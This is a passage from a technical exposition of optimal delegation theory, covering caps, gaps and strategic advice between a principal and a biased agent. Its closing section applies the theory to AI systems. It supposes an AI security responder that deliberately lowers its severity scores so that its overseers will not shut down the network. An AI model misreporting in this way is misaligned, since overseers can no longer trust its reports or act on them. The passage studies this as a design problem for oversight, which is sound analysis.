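Alonso and Matouschek based their analysis on what they called the effective backward bias,

T(m) = F(m) × (m − average of d below m).

This is the share of cases in which the agent wants m or less, multiplied by the amount by which m exceeds what the principal wants on average in those cases. The effective forward bias is the mirror image,

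S(m) = (1 − F(m)) × (m − average of d above m).

If T(m) is positive, the principal on average prefers an action below m in the cases where the agent wants less than m. If S(m) is negative, she on average prefers an action above m in the cases where the agent wants more than m. T(m) and S(m) always add up to m − D, where D is the average of d over all cases.

T(m) also measures what the principal gains by permitting one more action. Suppose that she permits only x and then adds a lower action x′, with m halfway between them. Every agent whose ideal is below m switches to x′. If her matched ideal is d, the switch reduces her loss by

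(x − d)² − (x′ − d)² = 2(x − x′)(m − d).

Summing this over the cases below m gives a total gain of 2(x − x′)T(m). By the same argument, adding a higher action x″ gains her −2(x″ − x)S(m), where m is now halfway between x and x″.

### When delegation has any value

A principal who decides without the agent takes the action D. Alonso and Matouschek found that some menu does better if and only if there is an m at which T(m) is positive and S(m) is negative. This means that the average matched ideal below m is less than m, and the average above m is more than m. The principal can then offer D and one other action, with m halfway between them, and the agents who switch to the new action move in the direction she wants.

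With a constant bias b and a uniform state, a suitable m exists only if b is less than 0.5, the limit found earlier. Credible advice also requires m to lie exactly halfway between the two averages, so it fails once b reaches 0.25.

### Gaps and the curvature of T

The principal must also decide which actions to leave out. The agent's choice can be treated as a series of steps up from the lowest permitted action, each leading to the next permitted action. The agent takes a step if its ideal action lies above the step's midpoint. A step of width w with midpoint m adds 2wS(m) = 2w(m − D − T(m)) to the principal's expected loss. The sums of w and of w × m over all steps depend only on the lowest and highest actions. Among menus that share these two actions, expected loss therefore differs only through the sum of w × T(m), and the best menu has the largest sum.

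If the principal permits every action in a range, the steps are tiny and the sum becomes the area under T. If she removes the middle of the range, she replaces the average of T over the gap with its value at the gap's midpoint. When T is convex (curving upwards), its average over a range is higher than its value at the midpoint, so a gap hurts her, while the reverse is true when T is concave (curving downwards).

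Differentiating T gives T′(m) = F(m) + (m − d(m))f(m), and differentiating again gives the curvature test:

T″(m) = f(m)(2 − d′(m)) + (m − d(m))f′(m).

A small gap of width w centred on m raises the principal's loss by T″(m)w³/12. To see where this comes from, write T″ as

f(m) + f(m)(1 − d′(m)) + (m − d(m))f′(m).

The first part, f(m), is the cost of moving agents to the gap's edges, which was a gap's only effect in the constant-bias benchmark. The gap moves agents with higher ideals up and agents with lower ideals down, so actions respond more strongly to the state. The part f(m)(1 − d′(m)) is positive if the agent is over-responsive, because a stronger response then makes the outcome worse, and negative if the agent is under-responsive. The part containing f′(m) matters when ideals are more common on one side of the gap. If the agent wants too high an action and lower ideals are more common,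 the gap moves more agents down than up and reduces the average bias.

Leaving a gap in an under-responsive agent's permitted choices therefore helps the principal only if the gain from a stronger response exceeds the loss from the scatter. When all values of m are equally likely, this requires d′ to exceed 2, meaning the agent's ideal moves less than half as fast as the principal's.

The test also helps to explain another of Alonso and Matouschek's results, that the best menu is an interval if the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Suppose that the conflict shrinks in proportion everywhere, so that the matched ideal becomes m + λ(d(m) − m) with λ below 1. Then

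T″(m) = f(m) + λ[f(m)(1 − d′(m)) + (m − d(m))f′(m)].

As λ falls towards 0, T″ approaches the density f(m). If the density is positive everywhere and neither curve is infinitely steep, T is therefore convex once λ is small enough. If delegation is valuable, it also remains valuable as the conflict shrinks in this way.

If T is convex throughout, the principal only has to choose the cap and the floor. By the earlier rule, a cap should equal the principal's average ideal action over the states where it binds, which puts the cap where S is zero. The same rule for a floor puts it where T is zero. The benchmark cap of 1 − b removes the top 2b of the agent's range, so halving the bias halves the amount removed.

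Hitzig and Niswonger (2022), in *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts*, give an example of delegation with a floor. A firm and a worker agree on the level of a benefit, such as health insurance, and ignore the effect on taxpayers. Together they act as the agent, and the government is the principal, which chooses the terms that courts will enforce. If the government cares only about efficiency and this outside effect, its problem is ordinary delegation. In the paper's uniform example, the parties want a benefit of θ/2 in state θ, and the government wants γ/4 more in every state, where γ is the weight it puts on the outside effect. The best minimum benefit is γ/2.

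### The uniform case

Melumad and Shibano (1991) solved the case where the state is uniform and the matched ideal is a straight line. With a uniform density, T″ has the same sign as 2 − d′, so the form of the best menu changes at a slope of 2. *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) restates their result that, if the slope is above 2 and the principal wants more extreme actions than the agent at both ends of the range, the best menu contains exactly two actions, both outside the range of the agent's own ideals.

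The table applies this to a principal whose ideal action is θ, where θ is uniform between 0 and 1, and to agents whose ideal action is kθ + (1 − k)/2. Each agent agrees with the principal at θ = 0.5.

| k | Slope of d | Best menu | Loss with the best menu | Loss if the agent chooses freely | Loss with the best advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.0093 | 0.0833 | 0.0119 |
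| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.125 to 0.875 | 0.0052 | 0.0208 | 0.0083 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.93 | 0.0017 | 0.0033 | 0.0044 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | no limits | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0112 |
| 0.5 | 2 | no limits, or only 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |
| 0.25 | 4 | only 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.0208 | 0.0469 | 0.0208 |

For an over-responsive agent, the cap and the floor are each k/(2(2k − 1)) away from 0.5, and the loss is ((k − 1)/(2k − 1))²/12. The limits greatly reduce the loss when the agent is very over-responsive. When k is 2, they cut it from 0.0833, which is no better than ignoring the agent, to 0.0093.

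A cap or a floor does not help when the agent is under-responsive, because the principal wants it to go further in both directions. If k is between 0.5 and 1, her best choice is to impose no limits, although the agent is too cautious in every state except the middle one. A gap in the permitted decisions would make the agent react more strongly, but the added variation in its decisions would hurt her more than the stronger reaction would help.

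When k is 0.25, the agent's ideal action ranges only from 0.375 to 0.625. In state 0.9, an unrestricted agent would choose 0.6, but from a menu of 0.25 and 0.75 it chooses 0.75, which halves the error. In state 0.55, it would choose about 0.51 if unrestricted but takes 0.75 from the menu, so the error grows from 0.04 to 0.2. The improvement in extreme states outweighs the harm in middling ones. The principal gains nothing from commitment with this agent, because 0.25 and 0.75 are also the actions she would take if the agent told her only whether the state was below or above 0.5.

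### Menus that mix ranges and single actions

T can be convex over part of its range and concave over another. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, derived the best menu for the simplest shapes. In each case, some pieces of the menu may disappear or coincide.

| Shape of T | Best menu |
|---|---|
| Convex | One interval |
| Concave | Two actions |
| Convex, then concave | An interval and one separate higher action |
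| Concave, then convex | One separate lower action and an interval |

Their method relies on a link between delegation and a problem in which the principal controls what the agent knows but not what the agent does. For example, a school decides how to report students' marks to employers. Permitting every action in a range corresponds to reporting exact marks in that range, and a gap in the permitted actions corresponds to giving one grade to a band of marks. If the school's payoff is T(m) when employers infer an average mark of m, the bands in its best grading scheme match the gaps in the best menu.

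The link provides a check on whether a proposed menu is optimal. The check uses a curve that equals T wherever the menu permits every action. Across each gap, the curve is the straight line that touches T at the gap's midpoint. It is zero below the lowest permitted action and m − D above the highest. If the curve is convex and never falls below T, no other menu does better.

The proof starts with any other menu, which earns the sum of w × T(m) over its steps. The drawn curve is never below T, so this sum is at most the sum of w times the curve's value at each midpoint. The curve is also convex, so replacing its value at each midpoint with its average over the step cannot lower the total. The new total equals what the proposed menu earns, because a straight line's average over a gap equals its value at the midpoint. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk caution that a menu can fail this check and still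 be optimal, although this cannot happen if T has, roughly, at most one interior peak.

Suppose the agent's ideal action m is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The principal's ideal action equals m up to 0.5 and then rises three times as fast, reaching 2 when m is 1. T is convex below 0.5 and concave above. The best menu for the principal permits every action up to 0.17 and the single action 1.10. It reduces her expected loss from 0.167 under free choice to 0.134.

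The best menu forbids the actions between 0.17 and 0.5, even though the two parties agree perfectly there. Under this menu, the agent takes 1.10 whenever its ideal exceeds 0.64. If the principal also permitted 0.5, the agent would use it as a compromise and take 1.10 only when its ideal exceeded 0.80. The principal accepts worse decisions in some states where they agree so that the agent takes 1.10 in more of the states where they disagree.

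Amador and colleagues constructed an example in which the best menu has a gap in the middle. The agent's ideal m is again uniform between 0 and 1. The principal's ideal is 0 when m is below 0.375 and 1 when m is above 0.625, and it rises steeply in between. The best menu permits actions up to 0.073 and from 0.927 upwards. It reduces her loss from 0.047 under free choice to 0.017, while a menu of only 0 and 1 gives 0.021. Repeating the pattern over a longer range produces a best menu with as many gaps as desired.

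### Regulating a monopolist

Alonso and Matouschek's application to a monopolist shows how much the distribution of cases can matter. In 1982, Baron and Myerson studied a regulator who could pay the firm or charge it. The law often forbids such payments, and the regulator can then only limit the prices the firm may choose.

Suppose that demand is 1 minus the price, and that the firm's cost per unit, c, is between 0 and 1 and known only to the firm. The firm's best price is (1 + c)/2. A regulator who gives equal weight to profits and consumers' gains wants the price to equal the cost. The bias is therefore (1 − c)/2, which is always upwards and largest for the most efficient firms. Since m = (1 + c)/2, the matched ideal is d(m) = 2m − 1, which has a slope of exactly 2. The first part of the curvature test vanishes, leaving

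T″(m) = (1 − m)f′(m).

The shape of the best menu now depends only on whether the density of costs is rising or falling. If all costs are equally likely, a fixed price of 0.5 and complete freedom give the regulator the same loss, 1/12. She should let the firm choose any price if the density rises throughout, and fix the price if it falls throughout. Alonso and Matouschek found that a price cap is best if the density rises to a single peak and then falls. The cap leaves the firm some choice only if the average cost is above 0.5, because otherwise it is so low that the firm charges it whatever its cost.

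Suppose the density of costs is 12c²(1 − c), so that the average cost is 0.6 and the density peaks at 0.67. The best cap is 0.62, and only the most efficient 5% of firms choose a price below it. Nearly half of firms have costs above 0.62 and so must sell at a loss.

Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk point out that the analysis ignores that such a firm may shut down. If firms can refuse to produce, lowering the cap drives some of them out of business, and all the gains from trade with them are lost. The best policy is still a cap, but a higher one. With the same distribution of costs, the cap rises from 0.62 to 0.75. About a third of firms now choose a price below the cap, and about a quarter shut down. Shutting down is equivalent to setting a price of 1, so the menu consists of an interval and one separate higher action.

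### Relaxing the assumptions

Martimort and Semenov (2006) kept the bias constant but allowed some states to be more likely than others. If the agent always wants b more than the principal, d′ is 1 and T″ = f(m) + b f′(m). An interval is best if T″ is never negative. With an upward bias, T″ can be negative only where the density falls so fast as ideals rise that it would shrink by a factor of more than about 2.7 over a distance equal to the bias. That is a very steep fall when the bias is 0.1, so for small constant biases the interval result does not depend much on the uniform distribution.

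Amador and Bagwell (2011) dropped the assumption of squared losses in *The Theory Of Optimal Delegation With An Application To Tariff Caps*, a working version of their 2013 paper. Their conditions use κ, the lowest ratio, over all states and actions, of the curvature of the principal's payoff to that of the agent's. With squared losses, κ is 1, and their condition for permitting every action between the floor and the cap reduces to T being convex. A principal whose payoff curves more sharply loses more when the action varies, so gaps in the permitted set are less attractive to her. For a family of payoffs that includes squared losses, their conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. Alonso and Matouschek had also considered more general payoffs for the principal, but in that case they required the two parties to agree in some intermediate state, which rules out an agent who always wants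 a higher action than the principal does.

Amador and Bagwell applied the result to trade agreements. An importing government knows how hard its own industry is lobbying for protection, and its trading partners do not. The agreement aims to maximize the governments' joint welfare, but the importing government wants a higher tariff than the one that would do so. In a standard model of trade, a cap on tariffs is the best agreement if stronger lobbying is at least as likely as weaker lobbying, and in some other cases too. Members of the World Trade Organization agree on maximum tariffs, and some charge less than the maximum, as governments under little lobbying pressure do in the model. The same conditions also yield a result that Amador, Werning and Angeletos found in 2006, that people who expect to be tempted to overspend may do best to commit to a minimum level of saving.

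Amador and colleagues extended this approach to menus with gaps. They showed how to confirm that a proposed combination of ranges and single actions is optimal, and their conditions also cover some payoffs to which the link with grading does not apply. In the example with the gap in the middle, the best menu stays the same even if the principal is up to twice as averse to errors in extreme states as in middling ones. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk relaxed a different assumption by allowing some ideal actions never to occur and others to occur with positive probability. This covers an agent whose ideal action jumps, as in the overreaction version of the running example.

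Sometimes the principal cannot remove an action from the menu. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) considers a proposer who always wants the largest possible reform, action 1, and a second party who can always keep the status quo, action 0. The proposer's matched ideal is 1 whatever the other party wants, so T′(m) = F(m) − (1 − m)f(m). If T is convex between 0 and 1 and the best menu contains both 0 and 1, it must also contain everything between them. A density that falls as m rises is sufficient for T to be convex, but not necessary. Letting the other party choose freely can therefore be best even for a proposer who always wants 1, because many of those who want a small reform would keep the status quo if no compromise were offered. If the other party certainly wants at least v, the proposer can remove every reform smaller than 2v, because even a party that wants only v likes 2v as much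 as the status quo.

When the agent makes several decisions, the principal can also limit them jointly. In the main example of *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022), the agent makes two decisions and wants β more than the principal on each. The agent's two ideal actions are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5 or more, the best separate limits would leave the agent no choice. The principal does better to limit the sum of the two actions to 1 − 2β and let the agent divide it. The two parties disagree only about the total, so the agent divides it exactly as she would, and her loss is half what it would be if she fixed both decisions. If β is smaller, the best set of permitted pairs of actions is more complicated, and a weighted average of two permitted pairs may be forbidden.

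All of these menus consist of definite actions. In *Prior-Free Delegation*, McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026) also let the principal offer lotteries over actions, which gives her another way to influence the agent's choice but adds some randomness.

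## Rare states in which the agent overreacts or underreacts

In the overreaction and underreaction versions of the running example, the rare states are those above 0.95, and the principal loses 0.2 if the agent is unrestricted. The best menu reduces this loss to about 0.00001 if the agent overreacts, but only to 0.153 if it underreacts.

The calculations in this section are original. They apply published results on advice and menus to two cases that the cited papers do not solve, and those results do not always fit exactly. For example, Crawford and Sobel assumed that the two ideal actions never coincide, whereas here they coincide 95% of the time. But the indifference condition at the border between two messages still holds, and the results on advice below rely on it.

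### An agent that overreacts

The principal wants θ in every state, and the agent wants θ + 2 in the rare ones. Suppose she permits every action up to a cap somewhere between 0.95 and 1. The agent still takes the right action in every ordinary state, because all the actions it wants there are below the cap. In the rare states it wants at least 2.95, so it chooses the cap.

By the earlier rule, the best cap is the principal's average ideal action in the rare states, 0.975. Her loss falls from 0.2 to 0.05³/12, or about 0.00001. Some loss remains because the agent takes the same action in all the rare states, while the principal's ideal action varies between 0.95 and 1.

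The principal does not need to set the cap precisely. A cap of 0.95 or 1 gives a loss of 0.00004, and a cap of 0.9, which restricts the agent in some ordinary states, gives 0.0003. Setting the cap too high increases the loss more, to 0.014 with a cap of 1.5.

A menu could make the agent act differently in different rare states only if it contained two actions whose midpoint lies between 2.95 and 3. The higher action would be above 2.95, and the principal would lose at least 3.8 whenever the agent took it. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk's check confirms that no menu does better than the cap.

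Advice does equally well. Suppose that the agent reports the state exactly when it is ordinary and sends a single message, "top", when it is rare. The principal takes whatever action an exact report names, and she answers "top" with 0.975. Nobody gains by deviating from this:

- In an ordinary state, the agent already gets its ideal action.
- In a rare state, the agent wants at least 2.95, and no message leads to an action above 0.975.
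- The principal's answer to each message is her average ideal action over the states in which the agent sends it.

The agent here wants to exaggerate only in rare states, whereas an agent with a constant bias wants to exaggerate in every state. In the rare states it sends the top message, where the principal already expects exaggeration, so the size of the disagreement does not affect her loss. Her loss would be the same if the agent wanted 200 more than she does in those states.

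This reverses Dessein's result that delegation beats advice when the bias is small and constant. Here, unlimited delegation gives a loss of 0.2, while asking for advice gives a loss of 0.00001. A principal who cannot enforce a cap should keep the decision and ask the agent for advice.

The cap is still safer because the agent only has to pick the permitted action it likes best, so the result does not depend on which equilibrium the parties play. The advice game also has a babbling equilibrium, with a loss of 0.083. Gordon's stability test covers only finitely many messages, so it cannot be used to show that the parties would settle on the precise equilibrium.

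### A menu for an agent that underreacts

In the underreaction version, the agent wants θ in every state and the principal wants θ + 2 in the rare ones. A cap doesn't help, because the agent never wants to choose too high an action. Permitting a high action such as 2.975 doesn't help either, because an agent that can choose 0.97 will choose it. To get a higher action in the rare states, the principal has to forbid actions that the agent prefers.

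Suppose the principal permits every action up to x and one higher action, h. The agent switches from x to h at the midpoint between them. She wants the switch to happen at 0.95, where the rare states begin, so she sets x = 0.95 − u and h = 0.95 + u for some u. A larger u brings the action in the rare states closer to what she wants, but forbids more actions that suit ordinary states.

In the ordinary states between x and 0.95, the agent takes x, which is too low by anything up to u. The loss from these states is u³/3. In the rare states, the principal's ideal action averages 2.975 and the agent takes 0.95 + u, which is too low by 2.025 − u on average. Apart from the 0.00001 that comes from the spread of her ideal actions, her total loss is

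u³/3 + 0.05(2.025 − u)².

This is smallest when u² = 0.1(2.025 − u), which gives u ≈ 0.403. The best menu therefore permits every action up to about 0.547, plus the single action 1.353.

The principal's loss falls from 0.2 to 0.153. Of the remaining loss, 0.022 comes from ordinary states, in which an unrestricted agent would have caused no loss, and 0.132 comes from rare ones. The agent takes action 0.547 in state 0.94 and 1.353 in state 0.96. In 40% of all cases, the state is ordinary and the agent takes an action that neither party wants. In the rare states, the agent's action is still less than half of what the principal wants. To raise the rare action to 2.975, she would have to set x at −1.075 and accept an action of −1.075 in every ordinary state.

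The check by Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk confirms that no other menu does better. The function T(m) equals m²/2 up to 0.95, falls between 0.95 and 1, and equals m − 0.6 after that. The check replaces T across the gap from 0.547 to 1.353 with a straight line that meets T at the midpoint, 0.95, and has a slope of 0.749. The resulting curve is convex because its slope rises from 0.547 just before the gap to 0.749 across it and 1 after it, and the curve never falls below T.

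Their theorem sets the line's slope equal to T's slope at the midpoint, but T has a sharp peak there because the principal's ideal action jumps. The proof still works because it needs only a line that passes through T at the midpoint and keeps the whole curve convex and no lower than T. In the 2025 published version of the paper, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk extended the link between delegation and grading to lotteries, which implies that the principal could not improve on this menu by offering lotteries over actions.

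The best menu has a gap however rare the disagreement is. Alonso and Matouschek found that a menu without gaps is best when the two parties are sufficiently aligned, but this does not apply when the principal's ideal action jumps. If the rare states have probability ε and the disagreement there is B, the best gap is about 2√(2εB) wide when ε is small. For example, if the rare states make up one case in a thousand and B is still 2, the best menu excludes the actions between 0.937 and 1.061, and the principal's loss falls from 0.0040 to 0.0038. The proportion of the loss that a menu can remove shrinks as the disagreement becomes rarer.

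### Advice from an agent that underreacts

If the principal lets the agent choose freely, the agent reveals when the state is rare, because it takes an action above 0.95 only in rare states. The principal might hope to use this information. For example, an investor could decide to invest 2 more than her adviser recommends whenever the recommendation is above 0.95.

An adviser who expects this, and does not want the investor to invest so much, will recommend 0.95 instead. Nearly all recommendations of 0.95 then come from rare states, so the investor learns to respond to them with a very large investment. An adviser who wants 0.95 now has to recommend a little less, and so does an adviser in a rare state. This continues until advisers send the highest message in so many ordinary states that the investor responds to it with only a moderately high investment.

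To see when this process leaves any useful advice, suppose the rare states are the top ε of the range and the principal wants B more than the agent in them. Let the highest message cover an interval of length L that includes all the rare states. The principal answers it with her average ideal action, which is the middle of the interval plus εB/L, so an agent at the interval's lower border is L/2 + εB/L away from that action.

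If the next message down covers an interval of width w, the principal answers it with its middle, which is w/2 below the border. The agent at the border must like the two actions equally well, so

w = L + 2εB/L.

The right-hand side is smallest when L = √(2εB), so w is at least 2√(2εB). At every lower border, the bias is zero and the messages on both sides cover only ordinary states, so by the difference equation the two intervals are equally wide. Every message that covers only ordinary states therefore has width w.

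If there are n of these ordinary messages, then nw + L = 1. Substituting for w gives

(n + 1)L² − L + 2nεB = 0,

which has a solution only if

8n(n + 1)εB ≤ 1.

Even one ordinary message is possible only if εB is at most 1/16. If εB is larger, the agent always sends the highest message and the principal learns nothing.

The derivation assumes that no border falls inside the rare states, which is true if B is greater than 1/2. At such a border, the agent's preferred action would be more than 1/2 below the principal's answer to the higher message and would have to be equally far above her answer to the lower message. But her answer to the lower message is at least half the border state, so the agent's preferred action can be at most 1/2 above it.

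Counting the highest message, there are N = n + 1 messages, so the limit on their number is essentially the benchmark's, 2N(N − 1)b < 1, with a constant bias b = 4εB. A disagreement that occurs only in rare states at the top of the range therefore limits the number of messages about as much as a constant disagreement four times its average size.

In the running example, εB is 0.1, which is above 1/16, so babbling is the only equilibrium. The principal always takes action 0.6 and loses 0.368, much more than the 0.2 she would lose by letting the agent choose. The following table keeps B at 2 and varies the probability of the rare states.

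| Probability of rare states | Ordinary messages | Loss with the best advice | Loss if the agent chooses freely | Loss with the best menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.368 | 0.200 | 0.153 |
| 3% | 1 | 0.155 | 0.120 | 0.097 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.053 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| 0.1% | 7 | 0.0055 | 0.0040 | 0.0038 |

In every row, the principal does better by letting the agent choose freely than by asking for its advice, because an unrestricted agent at least takes the right action in every ordinary state.

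### How rare disagreement makes ordinary advice vague

When the rare states make up 1% of cases, the agent sends one message for states from 0 to 0.4, another for states from 0.4 to 0.8, and a third for higher states. The principal answers with 0.2, 0.6 and 1. Her answer to the highest message is 0.1 above the middle of its interval because 5% of the cases it covers are rare. An agent in state 0.4 is 0.2 away from both 0.2 and 0.6, and an agent in state 0.8 is 0.2 away from both 0.6 and 1.

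In state 0.1, the agent can tell the principal only that the state is between 0 and 0.4, even though the two agree completely about that state and the nearest rare state is far away. Suppose they split this message at 0.2, with answers of 0.1 and 0.3. An agent in state 0.42 would prefer 0.3 to 0.6, so it would send the message meant for states between 0.2 and 0.4. The principal would come to expect this and raise her answer to that message.

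If the principal and agent keep adjusting to each other, the borders between messages move up until the highest message covers very few ordinary states. The principal's response to that message then becomes so high that the agent never wants to send it, even in the rare states. Three messages remain, and their borders return to the original 0.4 and 0.8, so the attempt to communicate more precisely about the low states fails.

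In ordinary states, the agent has no wish to mislead the principal. But when the state is near the border between two messages, the agent will send the neighbouring message if that message is more precise, so neighbouring messages must be equally precise. The message just below the top must be vague because of the rare states, so the message below it must be equally vague, and so on down to state 0.

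At a probability of one in a thousand, the seven ordinary messages each cover an interval of states about 0.13 wide. Because these messages are vague, the principal loses about 0.0013. If the two parties agreed in every state, the agent could report the state exactly and she would lose nothing.

Dilmé's small-bias approximation gives a width equal to the minimum found above. The communicable state in his formula is state 1 here, and all the bias lies in the rare states, where its total size is εB. The squared width in every ordinary state is therefore 8εB, so the width is 2√(2εB). Dilmé assumed that the bias is small and varies smoothly, and neither is true here, so the agreement is partly a coincidence.

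These messages are about as wide as the gap in the best menu, 0.13 compared with 0.12. A principal who can commit to a menu has to give up precision only once, near the rare states, but without commitment the same imprecision repeats across the whole range.

Each possible number of messages has two equilibria, and the highest message covers a longer interval of states in one than in the other. When the rare states make up 1% of cases, Gordon's stability test selects the three-message equilibrium with the lower borders, which is also slightly better for the principal. The losses in the table are for this equilibrium. The other three-message equilibrium has borders at 0.433 and 0.867.

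### Where the rare states lie

Vagueness spreads to every ordinary message only if the rare states are at the top of the range. The message that contains the rare states leads to an action above the middle of its interval. This makes the message less attractive to an agent at the interval's lower border, so the messages below have to be wide, and more attractive to an agent at the upper border, so any messages above can be narrow. When the rare states are at the top, all the ordinary messages are below them and so have to be wide.

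Suppose instead that the principal wants 2 more than the agent in the lowest 5% of states. The agent can then send one message for all states up to 0.447 and report every higher state exactly. The principal's average ideal action over the states up to 0.447 is also 0.447, so the action does not jump there and the agent never gains by sending a different message. The principal's loss is 0.145, the same as under the best menu, which has a floor at 0.447. An example is an investor who wants to buy heavily in the worst market conditions, when her adviser wants to buy very little.

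The near-perfect result for the overreacting agent also depends on the rare states being the highest ones. In those states the principal wants an action close to the highest one she ever needs, so she loses very little when the agent takes the cap. Suppose instead that the agent wants 2 more than she does in the lowest 5% of states. It still takes the highest permitted action there, but she wants an action close to 0. The best cap is then 0.73, which restricts the agent in many ordinary states, and her loss is 0.031.

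| Version | Rare states | Loss with the best advice | Loss with the best menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaction | highest 5% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Overreaction | lowest 5% | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Underreaction | highest 5% | 0.368 | 0.153 |
| Underreaction | lowest 5% | 0.145 | 0.145 |

Leaving the agent unrestricted gives a loss of 0.2 in all four cases. The principal gains from being able to commit to a menu only when the agent underreacts and the rare states are at the top. In the other three cases, the best menu has only a cap or only a floor, and the agent and the principal agree wherever the limit does not bind. The limit equals her average ideal action over the states in which it binds, so she would choose the same action herself after hearing the agent's advice.

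### The two problems in an AI system

Suppose a company lets an AI system decide how many servers to rent for its website. The system usually adjusts the number to the number of visitors, as the company would. In the busiest 5% of hours, however, it overreacts and tries to rent many times more servers than the site needs, because its training penalized outages far more heavily than waste. The company can cap the number at roughly the most it has ever needed, and the cap will almost never prevent a useful decision.

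If the AI system only advises, an engineer who receives an absurdly large request can interpret it as "near the top of the usual range" and rent that many servers. This solution and a limit on the number of servers both rely on the excessive action lying further along the same scale as the useful ones. For example, the limit would not stop an AI system from responding to heavy traffic by switching off the site's security checks.

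Suppose an AI system handles a company's security alerts and decides how many computers to disconnect from the network. For most alerts, it would choose the number the security team prefers, which rises with severity. The most severe 5% are signs of a serious break-in, and the team would want to disconnect nearly everything. The AI system would disconnect only a few more computers than usual, because its training penalized disruption. A limit on how many computers the AI system may disconnect does not help with this underreaction.

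The team could instead allow only small responses and one very large one. The AI system would then disconnect more computers in a serious break-in, though still too few, and would underreact to many moderately severe alerts.

The team could also ask the AI system for a severity score and make the decision itself. If the AI system expects any score above 95 to lead to a shutdown it does not want, it will give serious break-ins a score of 95 or lower. Once the team realizes this, it will respond more strongly to scores of 95, and the AI system will lower its scores again. In the end, the scores may carry little or no information, even about trivial alerts.

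This argument assumes that the AI system anticipates how the team uses its scores and adjusts them to get its preferred outcome. If it instead always reports severity honestly, the team can read the exact score and shut down the network when the score is above 95. In the running example, honest reporting would reduce the principal's loss from advice to zero in both versions. Her loss would fall by 0.368 with the underreacting agent but by only 0.00001 with the overreacting one, whose strategic advice already gives her almost all the information she needs.

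## Rare states that cannot be told apart from ordinary ones

In the underreaction version, a menu could recover part of the loss because the rare states were the highest ones, so an agent that took a high action was more likely to be in a rare state. In the indistinguishable version, the agent's action gives no information about whether the state is rare, because the event that makes the principal want θ + 2 is equally likely at every θ and does not change what the agent wants. None of the delegation papers discussed so far solves this version, but the constant-bias formulas are enough to solve it.

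### The part of the loss that no menu or message removes

At any given θ, the agent ranks all actions in the same order with and without the event, so it makes the same choice from any menu in both situations. It also sends the same message, because it cares about a message only for the action that follows. (The agent could behave differently if it liked two actions exactly equally, but this happens at too few values of θ to affect the principal's loss.)

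The principal therefore gets the same action, a, in both situations, and her expected loss at that θ is

0.95(a − θ)² + 0.05(a − θ − 2)² = (a − θ − 0.1)² + 0.19.

The 0.19 does not depend on a. Even a principal who knew θ exactly would lose this much if she could not tell whether the event had occurred. Her best action would be θ + 0.1, which misses her ideal by 0.1 in ordinary cases and by 1.9 in rare ones. In general, if the event has probability ε and shifts her ideal action by B, this irreducible loss is ε(1 − ε)B².

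The other term, (a − θ − 0.1)², is the loss of a principal who always wants θ + 0.1. In the terms used earlier, the matched ideal is d(m) = m + 0.1. The principal should therefore treat the agent as if it had a constant bias of 0.1 and always aimed slightly too low. The benchmark results then apply with the directions reversed:

- The best menu has a floor at 0.2 and no other limit. The floor binds when θ is below 0.2, and the principal's average ideal action in those cases is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.
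- The best advice has two messages, with a border at 0.7. The principal answers the lower message with 0.45 and the higher one with 0.95.
- If the principal ignores the agent, her best action is 0.6.

| Arrangement | Loss from the constant bias of 0.1 | Irreducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best menu (floor at 0.2) | 0.0087 | 0.19 | 0.1987 |
| Agent chooses freely | 0.0100 | 0.19 | 0.2000 |
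| Best advice (two messages) | 0.0308 | 0.19 | 0.2208 |
| Fixed action of 0.6 | 0.0833 | 0.19 | 0.2733 |

The best menu reduces the loss from free choice by less than 1%. The floor lowers the loss in rare states by 0.0039 but raises it by 0.0025 in ordinary states, where the agent would have chosen correctly.

A principal can sometimes learn about an agent's bias by letting it choose among several menus. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) studies an agent that knows its own bias, which the principal does not, and that picks a menu before it learns the state. If the principal is sufficiently averse to large errors, she gains nothing from offering a choice and does best with a single cap. If she is less averse, she offers one menu of moderate actions and another that allows more extreme actions but forbids intermediate ones, and the less biased agents choose the second.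 The menus separate agents because agents with different biases want different actions. In the indistinguishable version, the event does not change what the agent wants, so the agent's choice of menu cannot reveal the event.

### A small average bias can hide a large disagreement

The best menu, the best advice and the best fixed action depend only on the average disagreement, εB. The irreducible loss also depends on how concentrated the disagreement is. In every row of the following table, the average disagreement is 0.1 and the best menu has a floor at 0.2.

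| Probability of the event | Disagreement when it occurs | Loss if the agent chooses freely | Loss with the best menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0087 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0187 |
| 5% | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1987 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 0.9987 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 | 9.9987 |

A principal who knows only the average disagreement cannot tell which row describes her situation. If she assumes the bias is constant, she expects a loss of 0.01 from free choice, but in the last row the true loss is a thousand times as large.

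Correcting the average does not help much. Suppose an investor learns that her adviser's recommendations are 0.1 too low on average and adds 0.1 to each of them. Her average error is now zero, but her loss is still 0.19, because the correction makes 95% of her decisions slightly worse and reduces the large error in the other 5% by only a twentieth.

A record of good average behaviour is therefore weak evidence that delegation is safe. An agent with a small average bias can look aligned enough for Alonso and Matouschek's interval result to apply, and the best menu is an interval in every row of the table. But this does not imply that the principal's loss is small.

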